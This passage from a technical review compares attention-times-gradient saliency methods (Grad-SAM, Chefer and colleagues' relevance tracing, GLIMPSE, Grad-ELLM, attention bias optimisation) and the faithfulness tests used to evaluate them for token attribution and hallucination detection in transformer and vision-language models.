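The product is also more sensitive to noise than the sum. If an error halves the second token's gradient, its product also halves, but its rescaled sum falls only from 1.20 to about 0.87, or 27 per cent, because the attention term is unaffected. Errors in attention and gradient may not be independent. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) points out that attention weights also control how strongly gradients flow back to earlier positions. A misleadingly large weight in a late layer can therefore enlarge the gradients in the layers below it and distort the product there.

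A properly trained network could in principle learn a better rule than multiplying, adding or taking the larger value. It could even learn the product, since xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4 and a small network can approximate squares over a limited range. The failure of the MLP in the appendix is therefore stronger evidence of a problem with how Zhang and colleagues set it up than of a problem with learned fusion in general.

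Other researchers have trained networks on similar signals with more success. *AURORA* (2026) feeds gradient-based features into an MLP that detects hallucinations in text. It standardises each feature by layer and by module, subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, then trains the MLP on labelled examples with binary cross-entropy, the usual loss for yes/no classification. The gradients are taken with respect to the model's parameters, not its attention weights, so the results don't carry over to attention–gradient saliency. But the paper does describe its scaling and training objective, which the appendix omits.

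*Neural Message-Passing on Attention Graphs for Hallucination Detection* (2025) trains a network on a graph built from attention. The network detected individual hallucinated tokens better than fixed rules that average the features of neighbouring tokens, by margins the paper calls significant. Its inputs in that test were attention features without gradients. This shows that training can improve on a hand-written rule for this task, but it requires labelled hallucinations, which the attention–gradient product does not.

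*Learning to Explain* (2026) trains a model to turn attention patterns into token attributions, which is a different goal from detecting hallucinated tokens. The rule that best identifies which tokens a model used may not be the best one for detecting its mistakes.

### Quantitative comparisons of fusion rules

The closest numerical comparisons concern image classifiers. Sun and colleagues tested two versions of the product on PASCAL VOC, a set of photographs with outlined objects. They used the resulting maps as training labels for a segmentation network and scored its output by mean intersection over union, the overlap between predicted and true regions as a percentage of their combined area. Multiplying attention by the gradient gave a score of 69.1, and multiplying it by the squared gradient gave 71.7.

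Squaring gives the gradient more influence. In the three-token example, using absolute values, the scores become 0.006, 1.40 and 0.45, so the third token rises from about a fifth of the second token's score to about a third. The order stays the same and still doesn't depend on the units of the gradient. The result is somewhat uncertain, though, because another table in the paper gives 71.7 for a hybrid network with convolutional layers and only 68.1 for the plain vision transformer. If the simple product ran on the plain network, it was the better rule. More likely, both rules ran on the hybrid and the first table's label is imprecise.

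*ViTmiX* (Hogea, Onchis and colleagues, 2024) combines heatmaps from different explanation methods, also for a vision transformer, and reports that the geometric mean consistently outlined objects better than plain multiplication. The geometric mean of two values is the square root of their product, so for non-negative maps both methods rank the pixels in the same order. The gain must therefore come from the spacing of the scores. *ViTmiX* turns each map into an outline with Otsu's method, which picks a cut-off from the distribution of values, and taking the square root changes that distribution. In the three-token example, it turns 0.06, 0.70 and 0.15 into 0.24, 0.84 and 0.39. The best pair of maps scored 48.36 on the Jaccard index (another name for intersection over union), against 46.51 for the best single map.

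Two other papers show that additive rules can work once someone has weighted the inputs.

- *Fusion-CAM* (2026) merges two kinds of heatmap for image classifiers and measures the average drop, which is the confidence a classifier loses when it sees only the highlighted region. A plain sum of the two maps gave a drop of 17.96 per cent. Removing noise from one map lowered it to 17.10, weighting the two maps lowered it to 15.26, and a rule that adapts to how similar the maps are brought it to 13.25.
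- *Gradient-Skipping Relevance Propagation for Efficient Explainability of Vision Transformers* (2026) scores each attention head by a weighted average of two measures, one of flow and one of sparsity, and finds that either measure alone does worse.

Neither adds attention weights to their own gradients, but both undermine any general claim that sums fail. The steady gains in *Fusion-CAM* suggest that an unweighted sum is a weak baseline for judging the product.

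*GLIMPSE* (Shen, 2025), which studies large vision-language models, includes a "fusion strategy" ablation that compares ways of combining attention heads. Every variant multiplies attention by its positive gradient, so the ablation does not test multiplication against adding or taking the larger value. Weighting the heads by importance instead of averaging them raised agreement with human attention maps from 0.950 to 1.014, a small change compared with those from other parts of the method.

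*When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) compares attention and gradients as alternative ways to choose which queries a hallucination detector runs. On a Llama model, the AUROC was 0.931 with all queries, 0.922 with those selected by attention and 0.928 with those selected by gradients. Selecting by gradients also skipped more queries (45 per cent against 32). Balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rates for the two classes, was higher with attention (0.785 against 0.767). These figures compare the two signals as substitutes, so they do not show how best to combine them.

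None of these comparisons tests the product against the sum and the maximum for detecting hallucination in a language model. The only evidence on that question is the pair of words in the appendix.

### An experiment that would settle it

The test would take fairly little compute, because all the rules use the same inputs. A researcher would generate captions, label the object words as real or hallucinated, and run one backward pass for each labelled token. From the saved attention weights and gradients, a program could then compute the product, the sum, the maximum and a trained MLP without running the model again. Any difference in AUROC would come from the rule, provided that the heads, layers, earlier tokens and order of operations stayed the same. The order matters even for rules that rank single entries identically, because averaging the square roots of the products over many heads,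 for example, can rank output tokens differently from averaging the products.

Scaling needs the most care, because stretching the scores for the previous output tokens to run from 0 to 1, separately for each new token, would remove the drop in overall level that the hypothesis predicts. It would be better to apply one scale per layer to every rule, computed from a separate set of captions. The sum should also have an adjustable weight on the gradient, chosen on those same captions, so that it doesn't perform worse merely because attention and gradient have different units. The MLP should learn from labelled tokens in captions of other images. All the rules should use a fixed number of preceding tokens so that text length doesn't affect the score.

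The scoring could follow *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones* (2025), which computes the AUROC of several signals, such as entropy and token probability, on the same labelled tokens, both over the whole dataset and within each response. It also separates the first token of a hallucinated passage from the later ones, which would matter for object names that span several tokens. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) restricts the calculation to responses that contain an error, so separating easy prompts from hard ones does not raise a detector's score.

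*AdaIAT* collected more than 31,000 labelled object tokens, so gathering enough data is feasible. With that many, the standard error of an AUROC near 0.7 would be about 0.003 if the tokens were independent. Tokens in the same caption are not, so the researcher should estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole images. If the sum then matched the product, the gray maps in the appendix would have been only a display problem. If the MLP clearly outperformed the product, that would mean the product discards usable information. Multiplication currently lacks support, which it would gain if the product clearly outperformed a well-scaled sum on several models.

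## How do the published versions of the product differ?

All the published versions multiply attention weights by their gradients. They differ in how they treat negative products, how they combine heads and layers into one score, and where they measure the gradient. Researchers developed most of these options between 2019 and 2022, largely for models such as BERT that return one label instead of a text. Recent work on vision-language models has kept only some of them.

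### What happens to negative products

A negative product means that an earlier token made the output less likely. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, use the name AttGrad for the version that keeps the sign:

score = α · ∂ŷ/∂α

Here ŷ is the model's output for the class it predicted. In transformers, they compute AttGrad from the last attention layer alone.

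Barkan, Hauon and colleagues (2021), in *Grad-SAM*, keep only the positive gradients:

H(l,h) = A(l,h) ⊙ ReLU(G(l,h))

ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Since attention weights are never negative, this is the same as discarding the negative products. Grad-SAM then averages H over all layers, all heads and all the positions that attend to a token.

Barkan and colleagues found that most attention weights in BERT's 144 heads were close to zero, and that many of these had negative gradients. They discard the negative products because the many small ones could cancel the few large positive ones when added together. To test this, they had BERT classify news articles by topic using only the highest-scoring 20 per cent of the words. Its F1 was 0.921 with Grad-SAM and 0.778 with the signed product. Positive gradients without attention weights gave 0.911, so removing the negative values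 mattered far more in this test than multiplying by attention.

LVLMs-Saliency takes absolute values, so it counts support and opposition alike. This also makes the gradient's sign irrelevant, which is useful because the sign depends on what is differentiated. Grad-SAM differentiates a logit, while LVLMs-Saliency differentiates the loss, which falls as the chosen token becomes more probable. A word that supports the output therefore has a positive gradient in Grad-SAM and a negative one in LVLMs-Saliency. Applying Grad-SAM's ReLU to the loss gradient would keep the words that opposed the output and discard the ones that supported it.

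An experiment by Liu and colleagues shows the disadvantage. They removed the highest-scoring token from each input and checked whether the model's confidence moved in the direction the score predicted. For Yelp reviews of restaurants and shops, the signed product predicted the wrong direction in 2 per cent of cases, and the product with absolute gradients did so in 15 per cent. For questions about images, the figures were 6 and 25 per cent. The review models have a single attention map, so both versions pick the same top token. The 15 per cent is therefore the share of reviews in which that token counted against the model's answer. If captions behave similarly, some tokens will get a high LVLMs-Saliency score from words that made them less likely.

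### Adding up the heads

The sign also matters when one head's product is positive and another's is negative, as in the earlier example of 0.70 and −0.65. Suppose those products are for the word "dog" when a model is about to write "leash", and the same two heads also attend to two other words.

| Earlier word | Head 1 | Head 2 | Signed sum | Sum of positive parts | Absolute value, then sum | Sum, then absolute value |
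|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "dog" | 0.70 | −0.65 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 1.35 | 0.05 |
| "park" | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| "cat" | −0.40 | −0.30 | −0.70 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The four rules rank the words in four different orders. "Dog" comes first if we take absolute values before adding, and last if we add first and then take the absolute value. Tang and colleagues add first, but a reversal for one word matters little in their results because they averaged over groups of token pairs, such as all pairs in which a text token attends to an image token, for 500 images from POPE.

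LVLMs-Saliency takes absolute values first in its main formula, which could hide the effect that the hallucination hypothesis predicts. If the heads' values differ in sign more often for invented words than for correct ones, this step would raise the invented words' scores.

### Averaging layers or tracing relevance through them

AttGrad avoids the question of how to combine layers by using only the last one. Grad-SAM averages over all of them, and LVLMs-Saliency over a chosen set. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, instead trace relevance from one layer to the next. For each layer, they average the positive products over heads:

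Ā(l) = meanₕ (A(l,h) ⊙ G(l,h))⁺

They also keep a table R, which records how much each position has drawn from each original token. It starts as the identity matrix, because at first every position contains only its own token. Each layer then updates it:

R ← R + Ā(l) · R

The matrix multiplication gives each position a share of the scores its source positions had already accumulated. The old R stays in the sum because the residual connection carries the old vector forward. After the last layer, the row of the predicting position contains the final scores.

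Suppose a caption contains "dog", "it" and "park", and the model has two layers with one head each. In the first layer, "it" reads from "dog" with a product of 0.40. In the second, the predicting position reads from "it" with a product of 0.50 and from "park" with 0.15. All other products are zero.

| Earlier word | Average of the predicting row | Grad-SAM, before division | Chefer and colleagues | True share if the layers are linear |
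|---|---|---|---|---|
| "dog" | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| "it" | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| "park" | 0.075 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Leaving aside its normalisation, LVLMs-Saliency averages the predicting row, which gives "dog" a score of zero because the predicting position never reads from "dog" directly. Chefer and colleagues' method gives "dog" 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.20, which places it above "park". Grad-SAM also gives "dog" a score above zero, because it counts every position that reads from a token. In a text generator, however, this would favour early words. In a 700-token text, all 700 positions can read from the first token, but only the last position can read from the last token.

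None of the three methods gives the true shares in the last column. All three rank "it" first, although 0.40 of the 0.50 that reached the prediction through "it" came from "dog". Similarly, in captions, LVLMs-Saliency can credit a preceding word with information that the word's position had collected from the image. High saliency on the previous words therefore does not necessarily mean that the model relied on the text.

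The layer-to-layer rule also counts the passage through the second layer twice. The first layer's gradient already includes that passage because it measures the effect on the final output. Multiplying by the second layer's product counts it again, which is why "dog" gets 0.20 instead of 0.40.

The ranking also depends on the scale of the gradients. Suppose a program differentiates log p instead of the logit, and the model gives its chosen token a probability of 0.9. If no other logit depends on these weights, every product shrinks to a tenth. "Park" then scores 0.015, but "dog" scores 0.05 × 0.04 = 0.002, because its score multiplies two of these products. "Dog" now ranks below "park", although the model's use of both words hasn't changed.

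The rule is harder to control in deeper models. If every row of Ā adds up to 0.1, each layer multiplies the total in R by 1.1. The total is about 3.1 after the 12 layers of BERT, but about 446 after 64 layers, nearly all of it from indirect routes. This growth may help explain Shen's results for a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL. The rule produced image maps that correlated negatively with human attention when applied to every layer, but much better maps when applied to only the last 12. Shen attributes the failure to noise from the early layers.

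Both approaches are still in use. In their breast MRI study, Poolpol and colleagues compared Grad-SAM with Gradient Attention Rollout, which also carries gradient-weighted attention from layer to layer. The rollout method tied with one other method for the best score, 0.336, while Grad-SAM scored 0.412 (lower is better). The advantage disappeared when they used absolute gradients and averaged the maps over all three diagnoses, with Grad-SAM scoring 0.403 and the rollout method 0.409. LVLMs-Saliency also uses absolute values, so tracing relevance through the layers might not improve it much, although the averaging over diagnoses could also explain the change.

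*Self-Attention Attribution* connects layers more selectively. It discards links that score below 40 per cent of the strongest link in their layer (except in the last layer), then builds a tree down from the output. In one film review that BERT correctly classified as positive, the branches met at the verb "matched". The tree is easier to read than a full table, but words left out of it get no score.

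### Measuring the gradient along a path

*Self-Attention Attribution* also changes where the gradient comes from. It scales a layer's attention weights from zero up to their actual values and averages the gradient along the way:

Attr(h) = A(h) ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∂F(tA)/∂A(h) dt

F is the model's output, A contains the attention maps of all heads in the layer, and t is the fraction of the actual attention. The paper approximates the integral with 20 evenly spaced steps. With a single step at full attention, the formula reduces to the ordinary signed product.

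The extra steps correct the error caused by saturation. In the previous section's example, an attention sink and a saturated token on the curve F(α) = 1 − e^(−7α) had the same weight, 0.60, and the same product, about 0.06. If the sink's effect is linear, its gradient is the same at every step, so its score stays at 0.06. The saturated token has a much larger gradient at low attention, so its score rises to about 0.89 with 20 steps. The exact integral is 0.985, which equals the drop in F from removing the token.

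The integral's attributions, summed over all tokens and heads in a layer, equal the change in output when the layer's attention goes from zero to its actual value. A single gradient does not guarantee this equality. But the integration path passes through states that never occur in normal use, because the attention weights in each row sum to less than 1 until the last step.

Twenty steps require 20 forward and backward passes. Because the formula scales one layer at a time, a 32-layer model would need 640 backward passes for one output token, or 64,000 for a 100-token caption. The single-gradient product needs 100 backward passes for the same caption. Some of the work can run in parallel, and the paper reports about one second for a 128-token input to BERT, which has 12 layers. A caption with more than 600 tokens of context in a much larger model would take far longer.

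The evidence that the extra computation helps is limited. When the researchers removed the least important attention heads from BERT, the path method and the Taylor method performed similarly at most levels of pruning. With only a tenth of the heads left, accuracy on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, was about 60 per cent with the path method and about 40 per cent with the Taylor method. The integral may not account for the whole gap, because the path method also scored each head by its largest single attribution, whereas the Taylor method combined all of the head's products.

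The recent vision-language methods omit the integral. LVLMs-Saliency and the methods of Tang and Shen all measure one gradient at the model's actual attention weights, as does the formula Wang and colleagues introduced in 2023. *Look Clearly Before Answering* (July 2026) also applies gradient-based saliency to attention weights, to study how attention sinks contribute to answers on MME, a general test of vision-language models.

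### From one token to a whole answer

GLIMPSE (Shen, 2025) builds on the layer-to-layer rule to explain a complete answer. It runs one backward pass for every token in the answer and combines the results in three stages, with separate weights for heads, layers and output tokens.

Within a layer, GLIMPSE keeps the positive products, H = ReLU(A ⊙ G), and gives each head the weight

w(h) = softmax( (1/λ) · ΣH(h) / ΣReLU(G(h)) )

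The fraction is the head's average attention weight, with each position weighted by its positive gradient. It is high when a head attends to the positions where attention would help the output most. With λ = 0.5, the best-scoring value, two heads with fractions of 0.6 and 0.1 would get weights of 0.73 and 0.27. In a sequence of several hundred tokens, most attention weights are much smaller than these fractions, so the heads probably get nearly equal weights. This would explain why replacing the weights with a plain average reduced performance only slightly.

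GLIMPSE then normalises each row of the combined map to sum to 1. This solves the scale problem in the layer-to-layer rule but, like the normalisation in LVLMs-Saliency, preserves only relative saliency. GLIMPSE can therefore show relevance moving from text to image, but not a fall in overall relevance.

Each layer's weight is the total size of its gradients multiplied by a factor that grows with depth:

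a(l) ∝ ‖Σₕ G(l,h)‖₁ · e^(0.2·l)

The depth factor rises by about 22 per cent per layer, so the last 20 layers hold about 98 per cent of its total. GLIMPSE therefore depends mostly on the late layers, although it uses every layer. Without the depth factor, it agreed with human attention as poorly as the original rule did when applied to all layers.

(The printed update is R ← R + (I + aE) · R, where E is the normalised map. This adds the old table twice, because the identity matrix I already reproduces it. The second copy is probably a slip. If the code contains it too, indirect routes count for less than intended.)

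The last stage combines the maps of the individual output tokens. For the image map, the weight of token t is

β(t) ∝ p(t) · a(t)

where p(t) is the probability that the model gave the token and a(t) is the token's average relevance to the words of the question. A token with p = 0.9 and a = 0.3 gets 0.27 before normalisation, while one with p = 0.4 and a = 0.1 gets 0.04. In a two-token answer, the first would contribute 87 per cent of the final map. A second map, over the words of the question, uses relevance to the image in place of a(t).

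Shen tested GLIMPSE on VQA-HAT, a set of image questions with human-made heatmaps, using the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL. The main measure was normalised scanpath saliency (NSS), which rescales a map to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then averages its values over the 5 per cent of locations that people marked most strongly. An unrelated map would score about 0.

| Method | NSS | Rank correlation with human maps |
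|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.485 | 0.015 |
| Chefer and colleagues, all layers | −0.205 | −0.153 |
| Chefer and colleagues, last 12 layers | 0.591 | 0.171 |
| GLIMPSE | 1.014 | 0.250 |

GLIMPSE also did better than these methods when Shen removed the highlighted image patches and measured the model's loss of confidence. Shen tested only one model and reported the best-scoring settings, so the margin may be smaller elsewhere. More than half of the NSS gain over the 12-layer version came from weighting the output tokens. Without those weights, GLIMPSE scored 0.780. Shen tested the other methods in the table only with plain averages over output tokens.

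Shen offers only a few examples as evidence that GLIMPSE can detect hallucinations, and its agreement with human attention does not test this. In one example, the model described several dishes and wrongly mentioned noodles. GLIMPSE gave "noodles" a low score, but Shen attributes this to the model's low confidence in the word, which the formula includes directly as p(t). The example therefore does not support the claim that hallucinated tokens depend less on their context. The map for "noodles" highlighted a part of the image with no noodles in it, which could help someone trace the error after finding it.

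## Does the product find the tokens the model actually used?

In image classifiers and small text classifiers, attention multiplied by its gradient usually finds influential tokens better than attention alone. The evidence is weaker for decoder-only models, which write captions and chat replies one token at a time. The result also depends on how a token is removed, because the other tokens in an attention row can take up its weight.

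### How researchers test faithfulness

Nobody has a list of the tokens a network used, so researchers test attributions indirectly. Most often, they remove the highest-scoring tokens and measure how far the model's confidence falls. This drop is called comprehensiveness, and a larger drop is better. They can also keep only the highest-scoring tokens and measure the drop, which is called sufficiency and should be small. Suppose a model classifies a review as positive with 90 per cent confidence. If its confidence falls to 30 per cent without the top fifth of the words, comprehensiveness is 0.60. If its confidence is 80 per cent with only those words, sufficiency is 0.10. Deletion and insertion tests remove or restore a few per cent of the tokens at a time and average the results.

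These tests remove tokens, which leaves an input unlike anything in the training data. The model's confidence may fall because the input is strange, whichever tokens are missing. Researchers therefore compare each method with random scores, but the result depends on how they remove parts of the input. In their breast MRI study, Poolpol and colleagues first painted image patches black. Random patches scored 0.355 and the saliency methods scored between 0.346 and 0.358 (lower is better), so the test barely separated the methods from chance. Their main test, which blocks patches inside the attention calculation, separated them much more clearly.

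The alternative is to hide one fact in a long text, ask the model about it, and check whether the attribution falls on that fact. This test doesn't require removing anything from the text, but it covers only questions that the model can answer by copying.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace studied recurrent networks with an attention layer, which were common in text classification before transformers. They found that the attention weights often correlated poorly with gradient-based measures of importance, and that very different sets of weights could produce nearly the same prediction. They argued that if several sets of weights lead to the same answer, none of them can be the reason for it.

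Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They objected that Jain and Wallace had altered the weights for one input at a time, without checking whether a trained model would ever produce such weights. When Wiegreffe and Pinter trained whole models to imitate the original predictions with different attention, the resulting weights were less useful to a simple second classifier than the original ones. Liu and colleagues summarise the paper as claiming that attention can be faithful in certain cases.

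Serrano and Smith's *Is Attention Interpretable?*, also from 2019, is the most directly relevant to the product. They set attention weights to zero in order of rank, rescaled the rest to sum to 1, and counted how many they had to remove before the classifier's decision changed. Ranking by the gradient, or by the product of weight and gradient, usually changed the decision after fewer removals than ranking by attention. This was early evidence for including gradients, though it did not clearly favour the product over the gradient alone.

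These experiments used networks with far fewer attention layers than a modern transformer. An attention weight near the output of such a network affects the answer fairly directly. In a 32-layer model, many calculations come between most attention weights and the output.

### Does the sign of the score match the token's effect?

Most faithfulness tests check whether high-scoring tokens matter, but not whether they support or oppose the output. The faithfulness violation test, which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2022, checks this by removing the top-scoring token and counting a violation if the model's confidence moves in the opposite direction to the one the score's sign predicts. Liu and colleagues applied the test to nine methods, eight model architectures and nine datasets. They averaged the results over three ways of removing a token: cutting it out, setting its attention weights to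 zero, and replacing it with a blank.

The previous section gave results for the signed product and the version with absolute gradients. The other rows of the same comparison show which part of the gradient helps.

| Score | Yelp reviews | News topics | Image questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention alone | 31% | 28% | 40% |
| Attention × sign of gradient | 16% | 18% | 27% |
| Attention × size of gradient | 15% | 7% | 25% |
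| Attention × gradient | 2% | 3% | 6% |

Multiplying attention by the gradient's sign removes a large part of the violations, and so does multiplying it by the gradient's size. The size helps even though it leaves every score positive, because it changes which token ranks first, and the new first token is more likely to support the prediction.

The results were worse in transformers. Averaged over all the data, the signed product's violation rate was 7 per cent in the simpler models and 29 per cent in the two transformers, where it was computed from the last layer alone. Raw attention's rate in the transformers was 45 per cent, close to the 47 per cent for random scores. The two groups of models did not do the same tasks, since the transformers only answered questions about images. But when Liu and colleagues added layers to their review classifiers, violations rose for almost every method,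 so depth probably explains part of the gap.

The violation test covers only one token per input, so a low violation rate does not show that the rest of the ranking is right. In the transformers, the last-layer product had fewer violations than raw attention, but its comprehensiveness was slightly lower (0.127 against 0.136) and its scores correlated less well with the tokens' measured effects (0.131 against 0.360). The product was better than raw attention at distinguishing supporting tokens from opposing ones, but worse at ordering tokens by importance.

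### Gradients or layers?

If the last layer is not enough, the improvement could come from using gradients, from combining layers, or from both. Wu, Kang and colleagues (2024) separated these two effects in *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations*. They sorted an image's pixels into ten equal groups by saliency and replaced one group at a time with the image's average value. For every pair of groups, they checked whether the group with the higher saliency had the larger effect on the model's confidence. If it did, they added the pair's difference in saliency to a total; otherwise, they subtracted it. They then divided the total by the sum of all the differences to get a coefficient between −1 and 1, called SaCo.

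Suppose three groups have saliencies of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and replacing them lowers confidence by 0.2, 0.3 and 0.05. The first two groups are in the wrong order, so we subtract the difference between their saliencies, 0.3. The other two pairs are in the right order, so we add their differences, 0.5 and 0.2. The coefficient is the total, 0.4, divided by the sum of all three differences, 1.0, which gives 0.4. Random saliency gives about zero, whereas some of the older measures that Wu and colleagues tried ranked random maps above published methods.

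Liu and colleagues had tested the same four combinations two years earlier without presenting them as an ablation. The table shows the results of both studies. Higher is better for SaCo and comprehensiveness, and lower is better for violations.

| Method | SaCo, image classification | Comprehensiveness, image questions | Violations, image questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, last layer | 0.184 | 0.136 | 45% |
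| Attention, combined over layers | 0.245 | 0.073 | 43% |
| Attention and gradient, last layer | 0.378 | 0.127 | 29% |
| Attention and gradient, combined over layers | 0.456 | 0.318 | 21% |

The claim that gradients matter more than layers holds for two of the three measures in the experiments of Wu and colleagues. Adding gradients roughly doubled the score with or without the other layers, while combining layers raised it by 34 per cent without gradients and 20 per cent with them. The violation rates show the same pattern. For comprehensiveness, gradients alone did not help, combining layers alone made things worse, and only the two together gave a large gain.

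The bottom row is the method of Chefer and colleagues, which traces relevance from layer to layer. LVLMs-Saliency does not do this, so neither study tested it or a close equivalent.

SaCo scores also depend on how finely the researchers divide the image. The bottom-row method scored 0.604 with five groups and 0.365 with twenty, while last-layer attention scored 0.320 and 0.141. The advantage of using gradients and layers together therefore held with both groupings.

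The breast MRI study gives less support to the gradient. Last-layer attention, which uses no gradient, scored 0.407 on deletion, within the margin of error of Grad-SAM's 0.412. Only Gradient Attention Rollout was clearly better than both, and it lost that lead when Poolpol and colleagues averaged its maps over the three diagnoses. They conclude that part of the gradient's advantage comes from information about which class the model chose, which attention does not contain. That information is itself useful for explaining a particular word, since competing candidates share the same attention weights.

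### A planted fact in a long text

*The Fragile Truth of Saliency* (2025), by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, tests attribution in models that generate text rather than classify it. (This is a different group from the one behind LVLMs-Saliency.) The prompt consists of a system message, a long passage of irrelevant text, and a question, in that order. The passage includes a planted sentence stating that the password to the zone of Hagazin is "Yin". The words are made up so that the model cannot know the answer from its training.

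They first checked that the model answered "Yin", then computed the saliency of every prompt token for that answer. The hit ratio is the share of total saliency that falls on the system message, the planted sentence and the question. They averaged it over different positions of the planted sentence, in three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

At 10,000 tokens, the existing methods assigned between 94 and 99 per cent of their saliency to irrelevant text. None used the attention–gradient product, although the paper cites Chefer and colleagues' product-based method in its review of earlier work. Two methods used gradients. Gradient norm measures the size of the input gradient, and input times gradient multiplies each embedding by that gradient. Attention rollout combines attention maps over layers without gradients, and AT2 learns how much to trust each head's attention weights. The others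 estimate importance by removing tokens, weakening attention to them, or tracking how the predicted vocabulary changes.

The results are therefore not direct evidence about the product. They are also hard to compare across text lengths, because the hit ratio falls as the text grows even if a method gets no worse at picking out the relevant tokens. In the tests on Mistral-7B, about 72 tokens were relevant at both lengths. The last two columns below, calculated from the published hit ratios, compare the average score of a relevant token with that of an irrelevant one.

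| Method | Hit ratio, 1,000 tokens | Hit ratio, 10,000 tokens | Relevant ÷ irrelevant, 1,000 | Relevant ÷ irrelevant, 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal scores for all tokens | 7.2% | 0.7% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gradient norm | 10.2% | 1.2% | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Input × gradient | 13.6% | 1.8% | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| AT2 | 20.4% | 5.6% | 3.3 | 8.2 |
| Attention bias optimisation | 45.3% | 15.4% | 10.7 | 25.2 |

As length increased, the contrast between relevant and irrelevant tokens rose for all the methods in the table, but the hit ratio fell sharply. Each irrelevant token scored very little, but there were almost 10,000 of them. The few most important tokens may still rank near the top, but a sum of saliency over a region, such as the one a hallucination score takes over the previous output, is more likely to be distorted by the many small scores.

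Gradient norm and input times gradient did poorly on both measures. Even at 1,000 tokens, which is closer to the length of a LLaVA-1.5 prompt and caption, they assigned at least 86 per cent of their saliency to irrelevant text in all three models. On LLaMA-2 at 4,000 tokens, input times gradient had a lower hit ratio than scoring every token equally.

The test is also lenient towards attention sinks. The system message comes first and counts as relevant, so a method that put all its saliency on the first token would get a perfect hit ratio. But the test may be too strict about punctuation and words such as "the" and "of", which received much of the stray saliency. Zhang, Wang and colleagues treat this saliency entirely as error because they assume that irrelevant text has no causal influence on the answer, but these tokens may still affect the model's confidence by drawing attention away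 from others.

A second experiment avoids both the hit ratio and the assumption. The researchers deleted the lowest-scoring tokens from long prompts and checked whether Qwen3-14B still answered multiple-choice questions correctly. With half the tokens deleted, accuracy was 79 per cent for input times gradient and 81 per cent for AT2, against 46 per cent for random-level scoring. With 95 per cent deleted, accuracy was 10 per cent for input times gradient and 36 per cent for AT2. Input times gradient could roughly separate useful from useless text, but it could not pick out the few tokens that mattered most.

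### Attention bias optimisation

Zhang, Wang and colleagues propose their own method, attention bias optimisation (ABO). They developed it from an experiment in which one prompt contained three contradictory passwords and the model tended to answer with the first. When they added a number to the attention scores of the second password's sentence before softmax, the probability of the second password rose from about 14 to about 40 per cent, and the model's answer switched to it.

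ABO gives every prompt token a bias β, which it adds to that token's raw attention score in all heads and layers. It then searches for the biases that minimise

−log p(β) + λ · Σᵢ σ(βᵢ)

where p(β) is the probability of the chosen output token with the biases in place, σ is the sigmoid function, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty pushes a token's bias down unless a higher value helps the output. The final biases are the saliency scores. The search takes 50 to 200 steps for one output token, where the attention–gradient product needs a single backward pass.

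ABO had the best hit ratios by a wide margin, and with 95 per cent of the tokens deleted it kept accuracy at 51 per cent. But it gave about 85 per cent of its saliency to irrelevant text at 10,000 tokens. It also does not quite measure use, because a high bias shows that more attention to a token would help the output, which can be true of a token the model ignored. In one example from the paper, a model got an arithmetic problem wrong because it ignored the word "remaining", and extra attention to that word corrected the answer. The researchers corrected 45 of 50 such mistakes this way, after choosing the words by hand. The experiment shows that attention can change an answer, and that a token that contributed little could have had a large effect.

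### The product in decoder-only models

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, come closer to testing the product itself. Their method, Grad-ELLM, scores an earlier token i in one layer as

Hᵢ = ReLU( Σ_c w_c · λᵢ · v_ic )

Here λᵢ is the token's weight, v_ic is coordinate c of its value vector, and w_c is the gradient of the next token's logit with respect to coordinate c of the attention output. Summing w_c · v_ic over c gives the dot product g · vᵢ, which is the attention gradient. If λᵢ is the ordinary attention weight, then Grad-ELLM is the positive part of the attention–gradient product, although Huang and Chan do not describe it that way.

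Huang and Chan's main version replaces the softmax weights with raw scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1, which spreads the saliency over more tokens. The results relevant to the product are in an appendix, which uses the original softmax weights. They tested Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on two sets of film reviews and one of yes/no reading questions. They removed or restored 5 per cent of the tokens at a time and recorded how often the answer flipped. A high flip rate is good for deletion and a low one for insertion.

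| Method | Llama, deletion | Llama, insertion | Mistral, deletion | Mistral, insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.231 | 0.213 | 0.238 | 0.224 |
| Attention, last layer | 0.276 | 0.152 | 0.302 | 0.143 |
| Input × gradient | 0.265 | 0.144 | 0.260 | 0.143 |
| Positive attention–gradient product | 0.284 | 0.158 | 0.270 | 0.176 |
| Value Zeroing | 0.286 | 0.150 | 0.283 | 0.162 |

The product clearly beat random scores in all four columns. It narrowly beat plain last-layer attention in one column and lost to it in the other three. Value Zeroing, which blanks out each token in turn and measures the effect, beat the product in every column but took about 45 seconds per review on Llama, while Grad-ELLM took about a third of a second. So both the product and attention alone give a fast, rough estimate of what Value Zeroing measures directly.

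The comparison has two limitations. Huang and Chan used Grad-ELLM's results on their main measures to choose how many layers it combines for each dataset and model, which probably favoured it. All three tasks also have one-word answers, so they do not show how well the product explains a word in the middle of a caption.

Huang and Chan's main contribution is a fairer measure. Earlier "soft" tests kept each word with a probability equal to its saliency score, so methods that gave higher scores kept more words and looked better for that reason. Higher sufficiency is also better in these tests. On film reviews, random scores kept 80 words on average and got 0.132 for sufficiency, higher than any method except Grad-ELLM, while input times gradient kept 19 words and got 0.086. Huang and Chan correct for this by raising each method's scores to a power chosen so that every method keeps the same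 share of words.

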